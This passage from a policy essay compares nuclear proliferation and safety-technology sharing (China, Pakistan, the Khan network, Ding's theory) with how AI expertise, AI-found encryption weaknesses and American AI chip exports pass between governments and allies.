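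Thirty thought the United States was unlikely to adopt such a policy formally. Another seven expected "silent acquiescence", in which Washington would neither help an ally nor try hard to stop it. The secret aid to France, which Chevreuil cites as a model for a more active policy, is a poor precedent for helping South Korea or Poland get a first bomb, because France already had nuclear weapons when that aid began. Such help would also reduce Washington's influence over the ally, as William Foster, an American arms control official, pointed out in 1965.

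The older practice of refusing allies the means to make bomb material may be weakening first. Twenty-three of the experts thought it was disappearing, and pointed to a 2025 agreement on nuclear-powered submarines with South Korea and a declaration on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. Fourteen thought the Korean deal was meant to reduce pressure for a Korean bomb, and nine warned that it could lead to one. These are outsiders' opinions, not evidence of what the government intends. Elbridge Colby, who had earlier argued that containing China should sometimes come before non-proliferation, said after joining the Pentagon that the United States would "strenuously oppose" the spread of nuclear weapons.

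Four experts thought an ally that truly wants the bomb should build it without asking permission and present Washington with a finished weapon that Washington would have to tolerate. Britain and France did more or less that, and both eventually got help. But they built their bombs before the NPT existed and before American law required sanctions on states that test one. A new nuclear ally would face both the treaty and the sanctions. Some interviewees also thought the ally would need strong American protection for at least ten years while it built its arsenal, so it would be defying Washington when it most depended on American support.

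## China, Pakistan and the Khan network

China built its first bomb partly with Soviet help, and within two decades it was helping Pakistan build one. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan then sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies and middlemen. Researchers still disagree about whether Khan was acting for the Pakistani state or on his own.

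### What China gave Pakistan

China and Pakistan were both rivals of India and worked together long before they shared nuclear technology. When the United States stopped selling weapons to India and Pakistan over their 1965 border war, China became Pakistan's main supplier, according to the National Security Archive (2004). Pakistan also had American technology to offer in return. By 1968 its military had apparently given the Chinese access to American F-104 fighters, in breach of an agreement with the Pentagon, and China was giving Pakistan interest-free loans. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, Pakistan decided to acquire the means to build its own bomb.

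Khan is the main source for how the nuclear deal began. By his account, Mao Zedong and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, settled the terms in 1976. Khan went to Beijing for Mao's funeral that September and told Chinese officials about enrichment technology he had stolen from a Dutch company. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) adds that Pakistanis later helped build an enrichment plant in China, whose own programme was lagging, and that China sent uranium hexafluoride in return.

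The largest transfer came in 1982. Smith and Warrick, in *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*, report Khan's claim that a Pakistani military aircraft left western China with about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. The shipment came with the blueprint of a weapon China had already tested. Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* reports that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists knew of no other case in which a nuclear state had given weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use.

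Khan wrote these accounts under house arrest and had good reason to present his dealings as state business. China has always denied helping, but some evidence of Chinese help doesn't depend on Khan. In 1983 the State Department concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce bomb material and had possibly helped with weapon design. American and British intelligence later found Chinese text among the weapon documents that Libya had bought from Khan's network. American officials also told Smith and Warrick that they had known about the uranium for decades and had once privately confronted China about it.

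There is good evidence that China helped Pakistan with bomb material, and Pakistan almost certainly received a Chinese bomb design. It is less certain that Mao and Bhutto struck a bargain. The National Security Archive suggests that parts of the Chinese military, which had great influence over nuclear matters, may have decided to help.

### Why China became more careful

China began promising restraint when it wanted American reactors. In January 1984 it joined the IAEA, and Premier Zhao Ziyang declared at a White House banquet that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. An American official noted in the margin of a cable that this statement did not cover future conduct. Chinese officials later agreed in private that it did, but the Reagan administration never got that in writing. Congress then blocked reactor sales until a president could certify that China was not helping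 other states develop nuclear weapons, and no president did so until 1997.

China's conduct changed more slowly than its promises. In late 1992, months after China had joined the NPT, American officials were still worried about its "continuing activities" with Pakistan's weapons programme. When France complained about Chinese nuclear work in Algeria, China reportedly answered, "We got caught this time in Algeria, but this will not happen again". In 1995 a Chinese firm sold Pakistan magnets for enrichment equipment, perhaps without the central government's knowledge. American protests led China to pledge publicly in May 1996 that it would not assist nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. Intercepted messages suggest that a Chinese company was negotiating with Pakistan again within months, though it's unclear whether it delivered anything.

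The American documents support trade and China's stake in the nonproliferation regime as explanations at least as well as they support Kroenig's, which is China's growing military reach. The pledges of 1984 and 1996 both answered American demands, and China needed the certification to buy reactors. Helping Pakistan had more drawbacks than before, but China's original reason for doing so, their common enemy India, remained throughout. As late as 1991, Chinese officials described Pakistan's nuclear programme as a defensive check on Indian "hegemonism".

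### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). The next year Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, which was independent of Pakistan's atomic energy commission and competed with it. In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed. He also had older equipment to spare as his laboratory moved to a newer model, and he began exporting technology through the channels that had brought it into Pakistan.

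Iran was the first known customer. Khan is thought to have made a deal with it in about 1987, and parts arrived from around 1989 until 1995. A member of the network told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for the last of these parts. Khan may also have offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis apparently suspected a trap.

Khan first offered Libya enrichment technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official judged the project too demanding for the country (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2008). Libya bought some information from him between 1989 and 1991 and felt it had overpaid. It resumed contact in 1995, received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, and began ordering thousands more in 2000, eventually 10,000. It received documents on weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002. The network reportedly earned more than $100 million from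 Libya.

Libya got little for that money. The parts for the large order never included everything needed to build a complete machine, and inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked on a weapon. This supports Montgomery's argument that equipment and designs are of limited use to a country without experienced people.

The nuclear transfers to North Korea are the hardest to date. Pakistan began working with North Korea on missiles in about 1992, and nuclear transfers probably started around 1997. Pakistan's government claims they ended in 2001, but by other accounts they continued until 2003. North Korea may then have become a supplier itself. Investigators suspected that it had provided uranium for Libya, but the evidence was still inconclusive in 2005.

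The network collapsed within a few months. In October 2003 Iran admitted to the IAEA that it had used foreign suppliers, and authorities intercepted the German ship BBC China, which was carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December and disclosed all its suppliers. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that no official had authorised his activities. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Another container of parts reached Libya in March.

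Squassoni observes in *Closing Pandora's Box* that Khan's clients, rather than his own government, exposed him. Khan had apparently foreseen the danger and written to his Iranian contacts, urging them to tell inspectors that the Pakistanis they had dealt with were dead.

### Who the supplier was

Kroenig thinks Khan had his government's support. He argued at the Wilson Center that senior Pakistani officials wanted to "impose strategic costs on the United States" by arming its enemies when the two countries were estranged.

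Pakistan's estrangement from the United States could help explain Khan's later sales to Libya and North Korea, but not the decision to start selling to Iran. Khan's deal with Iran came during a six-year, $3.2 billion programme of American aid, when Pakistan and the United States were supporting the same rebels in Afghanistan. Washington suspended most of that aid in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service.

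The outlook of one group of officers may better explain the early sales to Iran. Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State* reviews a book by Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani police officer who took part in an investigation of Khan. Abbas argues that General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, and others like him thought that more nuclear-armed Muslim countries would weaken American dominance. Beg has denied knowing about any aid to Iran.

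Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister in December 1988, adopted a policy against exporting nuclear technology. She later said that military officials and scientists approached her several times over the next two years wanting to export it, and that the scientists believed they could "earn tons of money". If her account is accurate, generals, scientists and the elected government all had different views on the same proposal. Wellerstein had this kind of divided state in mind when he asked whose strategy should count.

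The reported sums support Wellerstein's other point, that money too small to interest a state can tempt a person. Libya's $100 million was about 3% of what the United States promised Pakistan in the 1980s, but a fortune for scientists on government salaries. Kroenig's null result on economic motives is weak evidence about private payments like these.

Other analysts consider the Pakistani state largely innocent. According to Dawn, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded in 2004 that the network was "essentially a criminal operation" that Pakistan's government did not direct. Clary's *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (2005) calls it the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. He argued that the state would not have taken part because the dangers to Pakistan were "too great, the benefits too small" (quoted in Dawn). Clary and Kroenig both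 reason from Pakistan's interests but reach opposite conclusions, which is a good reason to rely more on evidence about who did what.

Some of that evidence points to the army. Soldiers guarded the laboratory, and military personnel travelled with Khan to North Korea. In 1999 the government advertised export procedures for a list of nuclear equipment that included centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service reports that most experts think Khan must have had substantial logistical help from parts of the military and the nuclear establishment, but it describes the evidence of official involvement as "largely circumstantial".

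A disputed letter suggests that officers may also have had private motives. It is dated 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a senior North Korean official. DW's *Nuclear conspiracy* reports that, according to the letter, one Pakistani military official had received $3 million and another had received half a million dollars and some jewellery. Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, said the letter was untrue, and retired Lieutenant-General Zulfiqar Khan called it "a fabrication", according to The Hindu. A. Q. Khan supplied the letter himself, and it helps his case that others shared the blame.

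Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) quotes an unnamed specialist who thought the letter was genuine because parts of it contradict excuses Khan had made more recently. The specialist also thought the payments were bribes, since a government would not normally collect its fees in gemstones through two senior officers. If that is right, high-ranking people were involved but were not carrying out state policy.

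The Pakistani state's involvement in Khan's deals probably differed from deal to deal. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, places the deals on a spectrum of state complicity, with the Libyan sales at the private end. Abbas agrees about Libya. He thinks the military approved the first transfers to Iran, but that Khan acted alone in the mid-1990s, when Iran and Pakistan had opposing interests in Afghanistan. He also thinks the state arranged an exchange with North Korea in 1994 and that Khan made the later transfers there on his own.

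The exchange with North Korea is the strongest evidence of a state motive because Pakistan got missile technology it wanted. But even this is uncertain, since Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for its missiles with money.

These distinctions affect Kroenig's statistics. If the state did not sanction the sales to Libya, that pair probably doesn't belong in his data. All three Pakistani pairs might stay under a looser test of whether the government knew about the transfers and could have stopped them. Some of Khan's colleagues reportedly warned officials about him before May 1998, and Musharraf later admitted that he had long suspected him. To predict what an ally will do with a shared capability, a government therefore has to consider the motives of the people who will hold it as well as those of the ally's leaders.

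### Why the checks failed

The Chinese weapon design reached Libya about twenty years after China had reportedly given it to Pakistan. By then China had joined the NPT and promised not to help anyone get nuclear weapons, but it could not take back the design. If China had asked Pakistan not to pass the design on, the request failed.

Recipients can also pass on equipment, as with diverted AI chips, but they lose each item they sell, whereas Khan's network could sell the same information repeatedly. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive material, including weapon design information, existed as electronic files, which made it easier to spread.

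Several governments had chances to stop Khan early. Dutch intelligence began watching him in the early 1970s, and his employer moved him away from enrichment work in October 1975, two months before he left with the blueprints. Twice after that, American intelligence officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could follow his activities. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

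International rules on nuclear exports did not bind Pakistan because it had never joined the NPT or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common export guidelines. Its own export controls exempted agencies under the defence ministry, and Khan's laboratory had military ties. After 2000, Pakistan screened key people in the weapons programme every two years but reportedly left the screening of those at the top to their own organisations. Musharraf doubted that anything could stop a leader from leaking secrets, and suggested that nobody would check him if he were involved in a breach himself.

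Governments elsewhere enforced their export controls poorly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study edited by Fitzpatrick, put much of the blame on these controls and on Western suppliers who reasoned that someone else would sell if they didn't. Some of Khan's other suppliers may not have known what they were making. A Malaysian company that produced centrifuge parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

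The United States had more influence over Pakistan than anyone else but used it inconsistently. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work and restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left, and lifted its remaining sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again. These sanctions mostly punished Pakistan for acquiring nuclear technology. Western intelligence services also focused on acquisition and apparently missed Khan's turn from buying to selling.

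In 2000, American officials told Pakistan about their suspicions of Khan's laboratory, and Musharraf forced Khan to retire in March 2001. Yet Khan remained an official adviser, continued to travel, and had suppliers abroad who could work without the laboratory. His network signed a $13 million contract for centrifuge parts that December. Musharraf later said the early American information had been too vague to act on.

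Even the exposure of the network did little to change American priorities. In March 2004, six weeks after Khan's confession, Secretary of State Colin Powell announced that the United States would designate Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes military cooperation and aid easier.

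## Safety knowledge that states gave and withheld

While the United States was renewing its alliance with Pakistan after 2001, it withheld technology that helps prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated by accident or without authorization. This looks odd because a stolen weapon or an accidental detonation in South Asia could have started a war that harmed Americans too. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Ding (2024) asks why states that know how to make nuclear weapons safer have shared this knowledge in some cases but not others.

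Most explanations concern what the supplier might lose. Helping a rival keep its bombs safe can seem like approval of them, which hurts the supplier politically at home and among allies. The help might also improve the recipient's weapons or reach a third party. Ding argues that these explanations overlook the practical question of whether scientists can transfer the technology without giving away secrets.

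### Simple locks and complex ones

An early permissive action link, the kind of lock Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe, kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code. A competent engineer who hears of the idea can build a version of it. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead, so a thief can't bypass them without disabling the weapon. Helping another state build one means discussing how that state's warhead arms and fires.

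Other safety features raise the same difficulty. For example, designers try to ensure that a warhead produces practically no nuclear explosion if the explosive around its core goes off at a single point, as it might in a plane crash. Whether a warhead meets that standard depends on its exact design, which its owner will not want to show anyone.

Complex devices also require tacit knowledge, such as which parts tend to fail and which test results to distrust. Scientists are most likely to let a secret slip while they work together to pass this knowledge on. Ding argues that scientists on both sides therefore need a record of technical cooperation first. The supplier's scientists learn from it how to help without saying too much, and the recipient's scientists gain some reason to believe that the help isn't a cover for spying or sabotage.

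The theory therefore predicts that simple safety technology can pass even between enemies, whereas complex technology passes only where scientists already trust each other.

### Four American decisions

Ding tests this on four cases, using archives and interviews with people close to the decisions. The United States is the possible supplier in all four.

From 1961 to 1963 the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this episode as an example of a leader sharing technology because it served its own interests. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without compromising weapon secrets. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the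 Pentagon's top lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan, which the Soviets could easily learn about.

In the second case, the United States withheld complex safety and security technology from China between 1990 and 1999, although the two countries had cooperated on other nuclear matters for years. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that both sides were eager to work together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, and that they began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. Their weapons laboratories began working together only in the mid-1990s, mainly on protecting nuclear material. The scandal of 1999, in which a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, ended that work.

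Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Ding's third case follows the American refusal to share complex technology with Pakistan until 2003. The United States did help in simpler ways. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million since the September 2001 attacks to help Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. But the United States did not share its warhead locks. Some Pakistani officials would have been wary of them anyway, because they suspected American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

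The United States did share complex technology with Russia, from 1994 to 2007 by Ding's dating. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories had exchanged visits in early 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Their scientists began with joint experiments in basic physics before moving on to guarding nuclear material and, under an agreement of December 1994, exchanging information on the safety and security of warheads. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, helped start the exchange.

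### Trust, politics and the risk of spreading the bomb

The Soviet case is hard to explain by political opposition, because the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis both fall within those three years, when helping Moscow should have been about as unpopular as it ever was. But sharing a simple technology also provokes less opposition, because a speech doesn't require a treaty, a budget or foreign visitors to a weapons laboratory. Complex help requires all of these for years, and opponents can attack each one. Complexity may therefore have discouraged sharing partly by increasing political opposition, and this case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

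Russia and China make a better comparison. Both were nuclear powers under the NPT, so the treaty did not bar the United States from helping either with its warheads. The United States helped only Russia, whose weapon scientists had built close ties with American ones. But the two countries also differed in other ways. After the Soviet collapse, Russia had huge amounts of poorly guarded nuclear material and unpaid staff looking after it, which frightened Congress into paying for a remedy. China's arsenal was much smaller and seemed to be under firm control. US relations with Beijing had also been poor since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

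Pakistan is a weak test of the theory because every explanation predicts that the United States would refuse to help. The NPT bars American help with Pakistan's weapons, as it does with India's, and Khan was selling centrifuges throughout the period. But Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch does support Ding, since it shows that a recipient may turn down even sincere help from a supplier it distrusts.

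A harder problem is that governments decide whether scientists may meet at all. Russian and American weapon designers could build trust in 1992 because the Cold War had ended. Cooperation between the United States and China also seems to depend on government permission. The two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026). NTI helped bring experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026. The experts have met several times since 2018, so the official work stopped even though they were still willing to talk.

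Ding's explanation is most convincing about how much a willing government can help. Politics and proliferation risk mostly determine whether a government wants to help, and trust between scientists then limits how much help it can give. Nixon's decision made American aid to France possible, for example, but much of the aid's value came from conversations between scientists that nobody in Washington could monitor. The interviews warrant some caution, because scientists who took part in such exchanges are likely to remember trust between scientists as important.

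### How AI expertise crosses borders

AI expertise moves more freely than warhead expertise because most people who have it work for companies and universities and publish much of what they find. They take the rest with them when they change jobs. An engineer who has trained a frontier model knows which approaches failed, which can save a new employer months of expensive experiments. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the June 2026 order against foreign access applied the same idea to foreign employees.

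Companies have also trained their future competitors. Bucknall and colleagues describe Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers, and developers everywhere adopted it. The laboratory therefore strengthened both China's AI industry and American AI. Microsoft made the decision to open it, and the US government had no reason in 1998 to regard it as the transfer of a strategic technology.

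American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it was still ahead in 2022, the latest year with complete figures. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The two governments have worked together far less. They held one dedicated meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed that November that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

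Technical help with deployment also transfers knowledge. When a company's engineers help a ministry in another country deploy a model, they show local staff how to connect it to their data and how to notice when it fails. This mostly teaches the staff to use AI. Engineers who stay to run a large cluster of AI chips alongside local staff pass on more, including some of the skills needed to train a frontier model.

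Governments share expertise with allies most directly through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Britain's institute, which has access to some American models before release, has run joint tests with its American counterpart. A wider network of institutes first met in November 2024, and its members promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate".

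### When safety work reveals capability

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what is appropriate for the British and American institutes to share. These institutes learn more than the others because leading AI companies operate in their countries. For any information that would be useful to share, she proposes asking whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or do harm.

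If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information with the whole network by default. Examples include standards for testing models, definitions of AI incidents, and software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform. If the answer to either is clearly yes, the institutes should keep the information from the network but might still give it to one trusted ally. Examples include model weights and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies. The institutes should decide unclear cases individually. Thurnherr would withhold test results before a model's release and consider sharing them afterwards.

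Detailed test methods are among the unclear cases. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and their method would also be useful to someone who wants the weapon. The institutes also have reason to be discreet because companies often give them access voluntarily and may stop if their secrets reach competitors abroad.

Bucknall and colleagues, who include Thurnherr, consider the harder case of rivals. They identify four dangers in joint work on AI safety:

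- The work may make AI more capable everywhere. One example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a safety technique that also made models much more useful.
- It may help the rival more than the leader, through the results themselves or through the knowledge and resources that partners get in order to do the work.
- It may expose secrets. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, for instance, requires knowledge that governments keep classified.
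- It may give a partner the chance to do damage, such as by hiding a back door in software that both sides will use.

They judge two areas of research comparatively suitable for cooperation between rivals: verification, which means checking a promise about AI without seeing everything the other side does, and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for handling AI safely. Both are closer to McNaughton's speech than to the work inside Russian laboratories, because partners can explain a procedure without revealing how their best models work. The study shows where cooperation is least risky for rivals, but it did not set out to measure the benefits.

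The second danger matters less among allies, since a supplier may be glad to see an ally improve. Leaks remain a problem, and each government that joins makes them more likely.

### The encryption weaknesses of late 2026

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly enough to read the protected data. Anyone who discovers a faster solution learns both which systems need replacing and how to break into them, so the knowledge that makes people safer is also the dangerous capability.

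Researchers usually publish when the risk is remote. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described in detail how its researchers and one of its models had found better attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected systems in use. The discoveries that became public that December concerned algorithms in use, and the companies withheld the details.

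Talks with the government had begun in the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One of the bodies they told was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption "currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) recounts that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand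 quantum computers.

The New York Times reported the next day that the NSA had gone further in private some weeks earlier. The agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and leave any later work to a small team in close contact with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Reuters reported that all three had, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. The agency was also considering rules that could require security clearances for researchers and give it a first look at findings. The reports of a requested pause rest on anonymous sources, and the NSA disputed them on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

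Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not list who had access or mention any allied government. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

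At least one ally had learned of the discovery directly from the United States. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre's American partner had informed it through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as calling the discovery new and "valid". He would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office also endorsed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). It isn't public how early Britain learned of the discovery, or whether it received the method as well as the warning.

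Other allies seem to have received less. Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, reports that European Union countries worried that the United States was not telling them everything about the risk. Three days later, *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reported that European officials feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own networks. The fear is reasonable even if the NSA acts in good faith, because the agency also intercepts foreign communications and could exploit a weakness that others don't know about. There is no public evidence that it has used these findings that way.

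Ding's theory explains only part of this. The centre where Whitehouse works belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which has exchanged secrets with its American counterpart since the Second World War. That cooperation probably explains why Britain heard through classified channels. The encryption findings would have been easy to share with others, since a mathematical attack can be written down and sent to anyone, and a skilled reader may need no help to use it. The American locks of 1962 were also easy to explain, but knowing how they worked gave nobody a weapon. The encryption findings were kept secret partly because they were so easy to pass on, and the risk of proliferation explains the American caution better than any lack of trust between scientists.

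Washington could still share the remedy with everyone, since the post-quantum standards are public and the new weaknesses don't affect them. Allies can't easily judge how fast to act, and a government that has only the warning must take the urgency on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have brought their own move to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. A country's networks take longer to replace than a company's, so the later date may not mean that Britain knows less.

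## American AI chips for allies and partners

AI chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and stop them at borders. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, so the US government can use export controls to decide which countries get them in large numbers. It introduced a single set of rules for the whole world in January 2025, dropped it four months later, and has since made deals with individual governments.

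### One formula for the whole world

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed this for some countries much more than for others. (The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department.)

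| Destination | AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 favoured countries and territories | No licence for most buyers, who had to certify how they would use the chips | No licence if the holder met security conditions |
| Most other countries | Licences up to a cap, and more for companies that passed a security review | Licence normally refused |
| China, other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

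The favoured group consisted of twelve European countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bureau chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of goods to buyers who aren't allowed to have them, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. The group did not match the list of American allies, since it included Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, and left out Israel and 19 of NATO's 32 members.

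Poland was one of the NATO members subject to the caps. The rule measured computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip at the time, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counted as roughly 15,800 units.

- Each capped country could receive 790 million units between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
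- If the Polish government promised to protect the chips to American standards, the United States could double the cap to about 100,000.
- A Polish company that passed a security review could have 5,064 million units in Poland by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s, and these did not count towards the national cap.

The security review therefore mattered much more than the cap. To pass, a data centre's owner had to disclose any ties to the Chinese government or military and follow detailed security guidelines. The bureau set the company limit about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Poland could have built a large AI industry on these terms, but its own companies would have struggled to train frontier models at home.

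Cloud companies from the favoured countries could get a single approval to build in most of the world. They could put no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Even buyers in favoured countries had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier-scale model.

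The control on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known open-weight model had used. Officials meant to refuse almost all licences outside the favoured group because a single theft would be enough to spread a model's weights around the world. They did not control open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, and they placed no new restrictions on hosted access. Most of the world could therefore have used the best American models through hosted services, although only companies from close partners could have held the weights.

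The rule's stated aims were to prevent theft and diversion and to keep the American lead in AI. Its terms were consistent with those aims. Governments and companies could get more chips by accepting American security standards, but not by investing in the United States.

Exporters never had to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Industry and American partners had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most countries could then buy AI chips without a licence. The older licence requirements still applied to China and a number of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They also applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated, as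 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026.

### Deals in the Gulf

President Trump toured the Gulf in the same week that his administration abandoned the rule. During the visit, the UAE announced plans for a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, more than any other such site outside the United States (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building the first large cluster there, Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

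Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. On the Diffusion Rule's scale, 35,000 GB300s count as well over a billion units, which is more than the old cap for a whole country but about what one company could have had by then if it had passed the security review. At this stage, the Gulf was getting better terms than under the Biden formula, but not clearly more chips.

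Construction is also at an early stage. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the campus's first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by early December 2026. Their capacity is 4% of the planned total. Humain expected to start installing about 27,000 chips, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, in late 2026 and to deploy more from mid-2027. At Humain's ratio of about 3 kilowatts per chip, the two Abu Dhabi buildings could power some 65,000 chips, though they may still lack hardware.

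The UAE's terms improved again in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that lets the UAE government, two UAE companies and several American ones receive AI chips there without a licence. Freifeld identifies the UAE companies as G42 and Core42, and the American ones include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The rule also makes it easier to send military equipment to the UAE.

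The bureau was unusually open about what the United States gets in return. It cited decades of joint work against Iran and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chips as a reward for that help. The bureau also mentioned UAE investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025, so this figure probably includes a lot of money that has yet to arrive. Saudi Arabia has made a similar pledge, which its crown prince raised from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion during the November visit.

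The security terms are harder to assess. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE and praised the country's controls. The bureau's approval does not cover state-owned companies in general, and the usual bans on certain users and purposes still apply. But the UAE is now the only country in its export group that belongs to no international export control regime. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in that group. Licences for G42 used to cause arguments in Washington, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for such debate. The United States can still remove a company from the approved list, but that is a much bigger step than delaying one shipment.

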